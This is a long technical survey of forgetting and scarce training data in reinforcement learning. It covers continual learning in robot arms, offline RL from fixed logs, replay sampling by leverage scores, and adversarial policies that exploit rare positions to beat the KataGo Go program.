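In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall in one episode. The pre-trained policy always succeeded at the last two stages but had not learned the first two. The researchers used soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm from the parking study in the previous section.

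While the agent learned to use the hammer, its success rate on the last two stages collapsed, and it relearned them slowly once it reached them again. Fine-tuning alone was hardly better than training from scratch. With behavioural cloning added, the agent completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. Episodic memory came second and elastic weight consolidation third.

The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the interference must have happened in the layers that the stages shared. The researchers also measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to choose the pre-trained policy's actions in the last stage. After 100,000 steps, it still gave many of these actions a high probability, but its success rate was zero, so a policy can fail completely after forgetting only part of a skill. When the agent later relearned the stage, it found a different solution.

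Further experiments varied how many new stages came before the familiar ones. The table shows how much pre-training helped the agent learn the wall-pushing stage. A score of 0 means it learned no faster than an untrained network, and 1 means it succeeded perfectly from the start.

| New stages first | Fine-tuning alone | Elastic weight consolidation | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
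| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The scores for fine-tuning alone are too uncertain to distinguish from zero in any row. When the familiar stages came first, the agent practised them from the beginning and did not forget them at all. This is strong evidence that the delay before practice caused the loss. Larger networks did not reliably prevent forgetting within the tested range of two to four layers and 256 to 1,024 units per layer.

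The researchers applied retention only to the actor, since the critic does not choose actions. The critic's value estimates can therefore still become outdated, like those that misled the pendulum's actor when it returned to neglected states.

### Policy consolidation: a single task as a changing stream

The methods above need a clear point where the old skill is complete and the new training begins. A single task often has no such point, because the data change gradually as the policy improves. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) therefore introduces a method that protects earlier behaviour continuously.

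Their agent has a chain of eight policy networks. Only the first one acts. Each of the others learns to match its neighbours, and a penalty on change makes the deeper networks move more slowly. For network k, this penalty is

βω^(k−1) × KL(πₖ ‖ πₖ,old)

where πₖ,old is the network before the current update. With β = 0.5 and ω = 4, the factor in front rises from 0.5 for the first network to 8,192 for the eighth. Further penalties keep neighbouring networks similar, so the slow networks also pull the acting one back towards its past behaviour.

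Kaplanis and colleagues compared policy consolidation with several versions of PPO. When the task alternated every million steps between two differently built humanoid robots, only the agent with policy consolidation learned to control both. On single tasks, it did as well as PPO or better. The researchers also trained simulated sumo wrestlers, each against the latest version of itself, and then matched each final agent against its earlier versions. The final agent with policy consolidation beat almost all of its earlier versions, while some of the PPO agents lost to many of theirs. Like the tests from saved states, these matches can reveal lost skills that an agent's latest results do not show.

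But the performance of all eight networks dropped quickly after each change of task, so the slow ones do not work as backups. The method also has the same limitation as kickstarting, because it measures every divergence on states that the acting policy currently visits. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states where the choice of action matters most, but the agent would still need data from those states.

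### Parking and safety rules when the task changes

In the parking study by Nolle and colleagues, SAC kept its first skill for longer than PPO because of its replay buffer. The study also included Drama, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO policy inside it. Drama forgot as abruptly as ordinary PPO. The rules of driving stayed the same, but the policy trained inside the model adapted to the latest parking spaces.

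Each algorithm did about as well when it trained on a random mix of all four parking tasks as when it trained on them separately. The networks were therefore large enough for all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order of the data. The order also affected what the agents could learn. Agents that started with parallel parking, the hardest task, did worse on the later ones.

The agent had never properly learned to parallel park. PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time, even with twice as much training. The reward function treated a car facing the opposite way as badly parked, so the agent had to turn around unnecessarily. Changing the reward and the training settings solved the problem, which no retention method could have done.

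A change of task can also make an agent break a safety rule more often, even if the rule stays the same. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* describes a robot arm that must close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. One agent used constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected safety costs during training. Its violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when that change was repeated.

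An agent that combined elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for tipping the mug avoided these spikes. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the other agent, so it may have been safer partly because it did less.

The way a designer adds the penalty also matters. In a separate test with a running robot, subtracting the safety cost from the reward reduced the total cost to 393, while adding it to the training loss left the total at 6,423. All the results of the second version were identical to those with no safety penalty, which suggests that the penalty had no effect on training. This would happen if the program added the recorded costs to the loss as constants, which do not change the gradient.

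The study recommends replaying safety-critical states, but its replay method learned poorly on the running robot and ran out of memory on the two larger benchmarks.

### Larger models forget less, under some conditions

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters. Researchers have since studied forgetting in vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions.

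In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on one task after another, with no special protection against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points in two sets of tasks and rose by 2.4 points in a third. Adding elastic weight consolidation did not clearly reduce forgetting further, and it made the agents perform worse on average.

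These models used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA to it. Training changes only the matrices B and A, which have far fewer entries than W₀. Hu and colleagues found that the low forgetting depended on combining a large pre-trained model, low-rank adaptation and on-policy reinforcement learning. Removing any one of the three greatly increased forgetting.

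*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that size and pre-training alone do not prevent forgetting. The models learned each new task by imitating demonstrations. Without replay, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points. Replaying about 20% of the old data almost eliminated the loss. With 2%, the loss was about 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks trained from scratch.

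A short period of retraining restored the lost skills, which suggests that the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge. When a model fails a test from saved states, an evaluator can therefore retrain it and measure how quickly the skill returns. Fast recovery reduces the training needed for a repair, but it does not help a robot that needs the skill immediately.

The training method may explain why the two studies differ. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Language model developers often penalize this divergence. A similar penalty was essential for Video PreTraining, a 2022 agent. When the researchers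 removed the penalty, training collapsed after some initial progress, according to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

These results are average success rates on whole tasks, which hardly reflect how a robot responds to rare events.

### Deciding which behaviour to protect

A retention method preserves the old policy's mistakes as well as its skills. If the pre-trained policy reacts wrongly in a danger state, behavioural cloning on that state will preserve the wrong reaction. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop a policy from improving if the original was poor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, likewise point out that forgetting outdated or irrelevant knowledge can help a network learn. Gradually reducing the penalty, as in the NetHack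 kickstarting runs, lets the policy correct old mistakes more easily but protects its good behaviour less.

One way to avoid preserving mistakes is to test the pre-trained policy from each candidate state and store only the states where it succeeds. In the robot task, rehearsing only 100 stored examples was enough to maintain good performance, though with a larger drop at the beginning.

Knowing which states to include is harder. In Montezuma's Revenge, the later rooms were an obvious choice because the agent had to pass through them to finish the game. Even without retention, it would eventually have returned to them and could then have relearned what it had lost. A robot can't relearn how to recover from a push that never happens during training, so its designers have to anticipate the push, store examples of a good recovery and keep testing the policy on them.

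## Learning from fixed logs in which the dangerous region is scarce

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy collects no new data and learns from a fixed log, such as hospital records, hours of human driving or the output of an older controller. Researchers call the policy that produced the log the behaviour policy. In the earlier cases, the data usually thinned out because the policy was changing, which made the effect of scarce data hard to separate from the effect of the changing policy. If 2% of the transitions in a fixed log come from a dangerous region at the first update, 2% still do at the last, so a weakness there comes from the scarcity of the data or from the way the algorithm uses them.

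The agent also cannot collect new data to fill gaps in the log. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the behaviour policy never visits a state that the optimal policy would reach, no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy there. Such gaps are likely when the program that produced the log was itself learning. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) notes that such a program's visits gradually concentrate around the optimal policy, so the log's coverage decays before offline training begins.

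### How a maximum over untried actions spreads errors

Many algorithms train the critic towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over all actions a′, but the log usually contains only a few of them for any state s′, so the network extrapolates from other data for the rest. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and give three causes. The log may contain nothing similar to the pair (s′,a′), or too few samples to represent what usually happens next. Training also reduces errors mainly where the log has the most data, which may not be where the new policy goes.

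The maximum makes this worse. Suppose there are ten actions in every state, all rewards are zero, and the log contains one action per state. The network's estimates for the other nine differ from its estimate for the logged action by independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then on average about 1.5 above the estimate for the logged action, although every true value is zero. The update passes this excess, slightly discounted, to the previous state, where taking the maximum again adds another 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the estimates climb towards 147.

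In online training, overestimating an action's value can be useful, because the agent tries the action and the result corrects the estimate. In offline training, the agent can't try the action, so the error remains and the updates spread it to earlier states, including those with plenty of data.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, the algorithm from the pendulum experiments, on three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first contained a million transitions from a training run with strong exploration noise. The second was recorded by an agent as it learned, while the tested agent trained on the same data. The third came from an expert policy, so it contained hardly any record of what follows a bad action. In all three cases, the agent that trained on the log without acting did much worse than the agent that produced it. The agent trained on the expert log soon switched to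 actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

### Learning from another agent's experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed the shared-data experiment into a method they call tandem learning. An active agent plays and trains as usual. A passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but starts from different random weights and acts only during evaluation. With Double DQN on 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies disagreed on average in more than 75% of the states in the active agent's data.

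To test whether bootstrapping, the use of a network's own estimates as training targets, caused the performance gap, the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets. The passive agent's overestimation disappeared, but the gap narrowed only slightly. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse. It did better, relative to the active agent, when the active agent took more random actions and so recorded the results of more alternatives. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the gap is the combination of a network that generalises too freely and data that cover too few actions.

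Another version, the forked tandem, tests learning from a converged policy's data. The researchers trained an agent, copied it, and stopped updating the original, which kept playing to generate training data for the copy. The copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the copy instead trained on a frozen replay buffer, which held data from many successive policies. The collapse also occurred when the copy only learned to predict the frozen policy's actual returns, with no maximum and no bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for the actions the policy usually took but poor for the others, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will sometimes choose a poorly estimated action.

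A log from a converged policy can therefore be a bad basis for further training, however good the policy is. A longer log helps little, because a frozen policy keeps producing the same kind of data. These experiments measured average scores, not competence in rare states. But a wrong action in a common state can take the agent into states the log does not cover, where its next choice is likely to be worse.

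The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. In a similar experiment in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a passive agent that generated 10% of the data still clearly underperformed.

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. In a small maze, they counted how often the data included the cells along each agent's final path. The median count was 650 for the active agent and 37 for the passive agent trained on the same batches. The passive agents drifted into unfamiliar places, where the model's errors led to more wrong actions and kept them from recovering.

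Adding data from deliberate exploration reduced the problem, as did a small amount of live interaction. With a schedule that adapted to the agent's needs, interaction equal to about 6% of the log restored the active agent's performance. Chen and colleagues recommend recording exploration as well as expert demonstrations. For a dangerous region, this means producing near-accidents on purpose, which is often possible only in a simulator.

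### What conservative methods do where data are thin

Most offline algorithms reduce extrapolation error by keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, summarise them in one objective:

maximise J(π) − α × average of C(s,a) over the log

J(π) is the policy's estimated return, C measures how far the policy departs from the logged action a in state s, and α sets the strength of the constraint. In TD3+BC, a simple policy-constrained method, C is the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also discourages untried actions, but it does so through the critic, by lowering the values of actions with high estimates and raising those of logged actions.

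The constraint makes the policy depend on what the log contains. If the few transitions from a danger state show an expert recovering, imitating the expert is probably the best option available. If they show a crash, the constraint pulls the policy towards the action that caused it, and only the critic's estimate, learned from the same few transitions, pulls the other way. In a state with no data, the constraint has no direct effect, and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

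A penalty can also reflect how uncertain each estimate is. A common choice is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The penalty with 12 samples is then about 4.8 times as large as with 275, which discourages the policy from entering the region with fewer samples. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an advantage of such pessimism, which is that the data need to cover only the states and actions that the target policy can reach. Like the distribution mismatch coefficient, this requirement leaves out states that the agent enters only because something pushes it there. A penalty that lowers every action's value equally does not help the agent choose an action in those states.

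Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, show that a single value of α may not suit a whole log. They used a grid of four connected rooms, with the start in the first and the goal in the last. The controller that produced the log became more likely to take the correct action between the start and the goal, with the probability rising from 10% to 100%. The first room therefore had plenty of data, mostly from poor actions, while the last had little data, from nearly optimal actions.

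With the constraint weight α set to 5, CQL got out of the first room but failed in the last, because its value estimates there were unreliable and the constraint was too weak to compensate. With α = 20, it succeeded in the last room but copied the poor actions in the first. Jiang and colleagues argue for a weak constraint where data are plentiful and a strong one where they are scarce. This works only if the scarce data come from good behaviour, as they did here. If a log's rare transitions are accidents, a strong constraint would be harmful.

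They also tried prioritized replay, which samples by the critic's error, on a maze task with a four-legged robot. It lowered performance, even though the critic's errors were larger near the goal, where data were scarce. They explain that the sampling rule keeps changing the mixture of logged behaviour to which the constraint ties the policy, and that an offline agent has no new data to correct the resulting errors. Their own method, which retrieves similar past experiences when the policy acts in a poorly covered state, was competitive with other offline algorithms.

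### Reweighting by return or by coverage

Hong and colleagues study a different kind of imbalance, in which a few logged trajectories earn high returns and most earn low ones, as in driving data from many average drivers and a few very good ones. A policy constrained to stay equally close to all logged actions then mostly reproduces mediocre behaviour. They weight each transition by a learned factor w(s,a), chosen to raise the average reward of the reweighted log. One penalty keeps the weight entering each state roughly equal to the weight leaving it. Another limits how far the reweighted distribution can move from the log, which stops the weights from concentrating on a few rare state-action pairs.

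They tested this on 72 imbalanced datasets of simulated robots. In most of them, 1% to 50% of the trajectories came from a better policy and the rest from a random one. The method improved on uniform sampling with three offline algorithms, including CQL and TD3+BC. Its advantage was clearest when the trajectories began in many different states. In such data, a simpler rule that samples trajectories by their return can favor trajectories from a poor policy, because even a poor policy earns a high return if it starts next to the goal.

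Sampling trajectories by return can also reduce the share of rare recoveries in the training data, because a driver who skids and regains control may finish with a lower return than one who had an uneventful trip. Learned weights can treat parts of a trajectory differently, but they still favour the rewarding parts of the log. Danger states may therefore get little weight, since a good policy leaves them quickly or never enters them.

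In job scheduling, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that an offline agent's performance depended largely on the breadth of states and actions in the log, not on the quality of its solutions. The paper attributes this to the fact that, in scheduling, the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly and all trajectories have the same length. The log still needed enough samples around the states that a good policy uses. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues that even a high-quality log of expert driving must be sampled non-uniformly for a policy to learn from its rare events.

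### Finding unusual transitions without labels

Saxena and Scheinker, in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, sample by how unusual a transition is compared with the rest of the log. The calculation uses no rewards, labels or value estimates. First, it standardises each feature of the stored states: it subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a value z. If it uses only one feature, the leverage score of transition i among N is

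ℓᵢ = zᵢ²/(N − 1)

With several features, z² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a transition lies from the average while accounting for correlations between features. A high score means the transition would be unlikely if the log followed a normal distribution.

The choice of features largely determines whether the method works. An earlier version kept the directions along which the data varied most. This failed when the log recorded the choice among four actions as four indicators, 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. After standardisation, the three directions that distinguish the actions each have a variance of 4/3, while an unrelated state feature has a variance of 1. The action directions therefore always ranked first, and the score missed the rare region.

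The revised version selects the state feature with the heaviest tails, measured by excess kurtosis, which is the average of z⁴ minus 3, where z is the feature's standardised distance from its mean. The fourth power makes a small, distant group stand out. If a share ε of the transitions lies at distance z, it adds about εz⁴, so 1% of the log at a distance of 5 adds about 6. In one simulated log with 20 dimensions, scoring only the relevant direction multiplied the share of rare transitions by 32.8, compared with only 2.6 when all 20 dimensions were scored.

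The sampling rule then mixes leverage with uniform sampling. It draws transition i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − β)/N + β × ℓᵢ/Σℓ

The uniform part keeps common transitions in the training data. If β = 0.5, half of each batch comes from each source on average.

Rare transitions can gain only so much from this. Take a common group and a very small rare group with the same spread, whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. The score is a squared distance, so a rare transition scores about Δ² + 1 times as much as a common one. In the mixture, the rare group's share therefore rises by a factor of at most

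1 + βΔ²

With β = 0.5, the factor is 13.5 for Δ = 5 and 51 for Δ = 10. It depends on how different the rare group is, not on how rare it is, so a rare event that looks almost like routine operation is sampled hardly more often. In the earlier replay buffer calculation, uniform sampling drew a one-in-100,000 transition about once every 390 batches. A factor of 13.5 shortens that interval to about 29 batches, but for a one-in-10-million transition the interval is still about 2,900.

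### Why full importance weighting cancels the method

Prioritized replay usually includes importance weights to keep the training objective unchanged. A transition drawn with probability pᵢ gets the weight 1/(Npᵢ), so one drawn ten times as often as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much each time. If gᵢ is the gradient from transition i, the expected update is

Σ pᵢ × [1/(Npᵢ)] × gᵢ = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ

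The right-hand side is the expected gradient under uniform sampling. The probabilities cancel, which removes the extra emphasis on rare transitions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove more generally that any non-uniform sampling rule has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with a different loss function. Sampling rare transitions more often thus amounts to giving their errors more weight in the objective. With full correction, the sampling rule can still make the gradient less noisy by replacing a rare state's large, occasional updates with small, frequent ones, but the state's total influence stays the same.

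Saxena and Scheinker therefore leave out the correction. Omitting it is less risky with their score than with one based on the critic's errors. Sampling by error favours surprising outcomes, so it can distort the estimated chance of each outcome. Because their score depends only on the state, the recorded outcomes of an action in that state keep their original proportions.

### Two rooms and a robot arm

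In the paper's first experiment, an agent has to reach a goal in the main room of a grid world. A corridor connects this room to an annex. The fixed log has about 275 samples per cell in the main room but only about 12 in the corridor and annex. (The paper also gives the rare region's share as 5% of 40,000 transitions, which would be about 29 per cell.) To leave the annex, the agent needs value estimates that training has passed back from the goal through the main room and the corridor.

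The researchers trained a small Q-network and then placed the agent in each cell, so the test measured competence in the rare region directly. Besides the mixture above, they tried a "tail-flat" rule, which uses the scores only to find the top tenth of transitions and samples evenly from those. The value errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the exact optimal values, and all figures are averages over 20 runs.

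| Source of the training batches | Success from the rare region | Value error, rare region | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 88.2% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized replay | 88.8% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Half by leverage | 94.1% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Half tail-flat | 97.8% | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Three quarters tail-flat | 98.9% | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Half from the rare region, using labels | 98.7% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

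The best label-free rule cut failures in the rare region from about 12% to 1%. It also made the value error in the main room almost three times as large, although the agent still reached the goal from there. The log and its share of rare-region data never changed, so the failures under uniform sampling happened because too few of the necessary examples reached the batches, not because data disappeared during training.

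The second task was harder for the method. A simulated arm with three joints pushes a disc to a goal. In 950 logged episodes the way is clear, and in 35 the arm has to push the disc around an obstacle. The two kinds of episode differ in where the goal lies relative to the disc and the obstacle. No single coordinate captures this difference, because the positions of the disc and the goal cover the same range in both kinds. The kurtosis rule therefore selected a joint angle that had little to do with the difference, and scoring individual transitions did not help. Success on the rare task was 0.51 with half the batch drawn by leverage and 0.49 with uniform sampling.

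Saxena and Scheinker then divided each episode into windows of 24 steps. They described each window by the goal's position, its offset from the disc and its distance from the disc, and drew half of each batch from the most unusual tenth of windows. The rare task's share of transitions in a batch rose from 6.9% to 22%, and its success rate rose from 0.49 to 0.69. When they used labels to split batches evenly between the two tasks, the rare task's success rate was 0.74. Success on the common task stayed at 1.00 throughout.

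The method recovered most of the benefit of labels, but someone still had to realise that the goal's relation to the disc mattered. An engineer who does not know what makes a danger state unusual could choose features that hide it. Unusual transitions may also be harmless or come from faulty sensors. No sampling rule can recover an event that is missing from the log.

### Dropping the log when live training begins

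Developers often train a policy offline and then let it improve through live interaction. The data can narrow again during this second stage, and keeping the old log is one way to prevent that. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested live training without the old log in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL and another common offline algorithm fell to almost 0% success at the start of live training and did not recover. Both worked as intended when the training batches still included the old data.

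The researchers also varied the share of old data in each batch from 0% to 25%. The critic's error on the old data grew more when that share was smaller, while its error on the new data stayed small in every case. A developer who monitored only the usual training error would have missed the growing error on the old data.

Pessimism made the problem worse because offline training had given low values to all states and actions outside the log. The first live episodes included some of these, and their low values entered the targets for the new data, which pushed the estimates down further. The policy had lost its skill by the time the critic recovered from this "downward spiral".

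Zhou and colleagues run the frozen policy for 5,000 steps before any training, then discard the log and train the policy on the new data with an ordinary online algorithm. These warm-up data bridge the gap between the old distribution and the new one. The method usually learned faster and reached a higher score than methods that kept the entire log. On a real robot arm that inserts a peg, it raised success from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A competing method that kept the log in its buffer but started with an untrained policy had no successes after 50 minutes.

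There is therefore a good case for discarding the log if the aim is a higher score. Training on a large log takes more computation, and continued pessimism slows improvement. But the warm-up contains rare states only as often as the pre-trained policy reaches them. Zhou and colleagues also compared the policy before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that it had remembered what was relevant to the new training and unlearned "potentially irrelevant information". That information could include a recovery that the agent has not needed since live training began.

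In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for deciding whether to keep the log, which is to compare the pre-trained policy's return with the average return in the log and keep whichever is better. Methods that relied on the policy won in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better, and methods that replayed the log won in 19 of the 23 where the log was better. Across all 63 settings tested, the rule was right in 45 and clearly wrong in three.

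The rule is meant to maximise return, and Li and colleagues leave the log's coverage to future work. Their measurements suggest why coverage matters for rare states. In an example where the log was better than the policy, discarding the log pushed the critic's loss on the old data above 1,000. In another, where the policy was better, discarding the log was the right choice for the score, but the loss still rose to nearly 100. An agent that later returned to the old states would have to rely on the critic's less accurate estimates.

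A third option is to discard the log but freeze part of the network. Many offline algorithms include a model of the logged actions, trained by behavioural cloning. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that continuing this training without the log destroys what the model has learned, because it now imitates the agent's own recent actions. Cloning preserved skills in the NetHack study because it used stored states from the old data, but here the same kind of training loss erased them. The model's error on held-out logged actions rose sharply within 100,000 steps, and changing the strength of the cloning loss by a factor of ten in either direction did not help.

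Freezing the model prevented the collapse. The table shows success after a million live steps on two simulated tasks, moving cubes with a robot arm and playing football with a four-legged robot.

| When cloning stopped | Cubes | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

The frozen model must be able to represent several different good actions for the same state. With a simpler policy that could represent only one action plus noise, performance collapsed even without cloning. Freezing also protects only part of the agent. In one of the algorithms, the frozen model generates several actions and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. In a danger state, the model may still generate the right recovery, but the critic now trains only on new data and may rate another action higher.

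Where storage and privacy rules allow, a developer could discard the routine part of the log and keep the scarce data from the dangerous region. Keeping whole sequences would be better than keeping single transitions, given what Panahi and colleagues found about targets that no update corrects. Zhou and colleagues and Islam and colleagues both used old data to measure what fine-tuning had damaged. The same check could cover the dangerous region if the developer reports its errors separately from those on the rest of the log.

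## Go programs that lose from positions self-play seldom reaches

Unlike an offline agent, which is limited to the data in its log, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself can produce as much new data as its computers allow. But the same policy chooses both players' moves, so the positions it avoids stay rare in the training data. Another player can still create those positions on purpose. Researchers have trained Go opponents that do this and beat programs stronger than any human.

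### How self-play narrows the data

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program. Given a board position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations, using the probabilities to choose which moves to try and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches. In training, KataGo plays against itself using search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. Search plays better than the network alone, so learning to predict its moves improves the network. The better network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats.

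Self-play produces an unusual position only if the program plays the moves that lead there. If a position arises only after one player makes five particular moves, each of which the program would choose 1% of the time, it comes up about once in 10 billion games. KataGo's public training run had produced 106 million games by autumn 2026, so it would contain about 0.01 examples on average. An opponent that makes the five moves deliberately can reach the position in every game, as long as the program gives its usual replies.

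Even when such a position arises, self-play may not correct a mistake about it. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the player whose group it is has no reason to defend it, and the opponent, which uses the same network, has no reason to attack. The group survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration and trap a program in such an equilibrium.

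### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. KataGo did not learn during the attack, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

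The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It first faced early versions that played without search, then later versions, and finally the strongest version with more and more search.

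When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to pass too early and lose on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

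| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps because it may find the capture before it happens, but the search relies on the same network that evaluates the ring of stones incorrectly.

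The adversary loses to amateur Go players, whom KataGo beats easily. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents therefore did not reveal the weakness, although many players had used the program for years.

Humans can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

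### Lost or never learned?

If KataGo could once handle cyclic groups and lost that ability during training, some earlier version should handle them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared an early version, one from about a quarter of the way through training, and the latest, all without search. The adversary that beat the latest version also did well against the middle one, but not against the early one. An adversary trained against the early version did poorly against the other two.

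The early version may have resisted the adversary because it had a skill that KataGo later lost. Another possible explanation is that the adversary wins only if its opponent first builds a ring, which a weaker program may do less often. The comparison covers whole games, so it does not separate these explanations. A better test would start every saved version from the same cyclic positions and check whether it defends the ring. Researchers could run this test because KataGo's training history is public.

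In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer describes how the network never properly learned to handle cyclic groups, which loop back on themselves. He says they are probably not completely absent from the training data but are "very rare". The network therefore extrapolates from ordinary groups. An eye is usually false, meaning it gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. Players often use this rule, but it can fail for a cyclic group, where two apparently false eyes may keep the group alive.

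Several independently trained programs share the weakness, which also fits this account better than the idea that each one forgot separately. But neither Wu's explanation nor the comparison of versions rules out forgetting. The network could have evaluated some cyclic groups correctly early in training and then lost that ability as it came to rely on a rule that works for common shapes.

KataGo networks can also forget other things. Wu trained one further for a few months on 9×9 boards alone. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of specialised versions, warns that this network "will have forgotten" how to evaluate other board sizes accurately.

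### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits.

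Tseng and colleagues then tested later networks and two other defences. In iterated adversarial training, they alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, so for the last defence they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

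| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
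| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computation as training its target.

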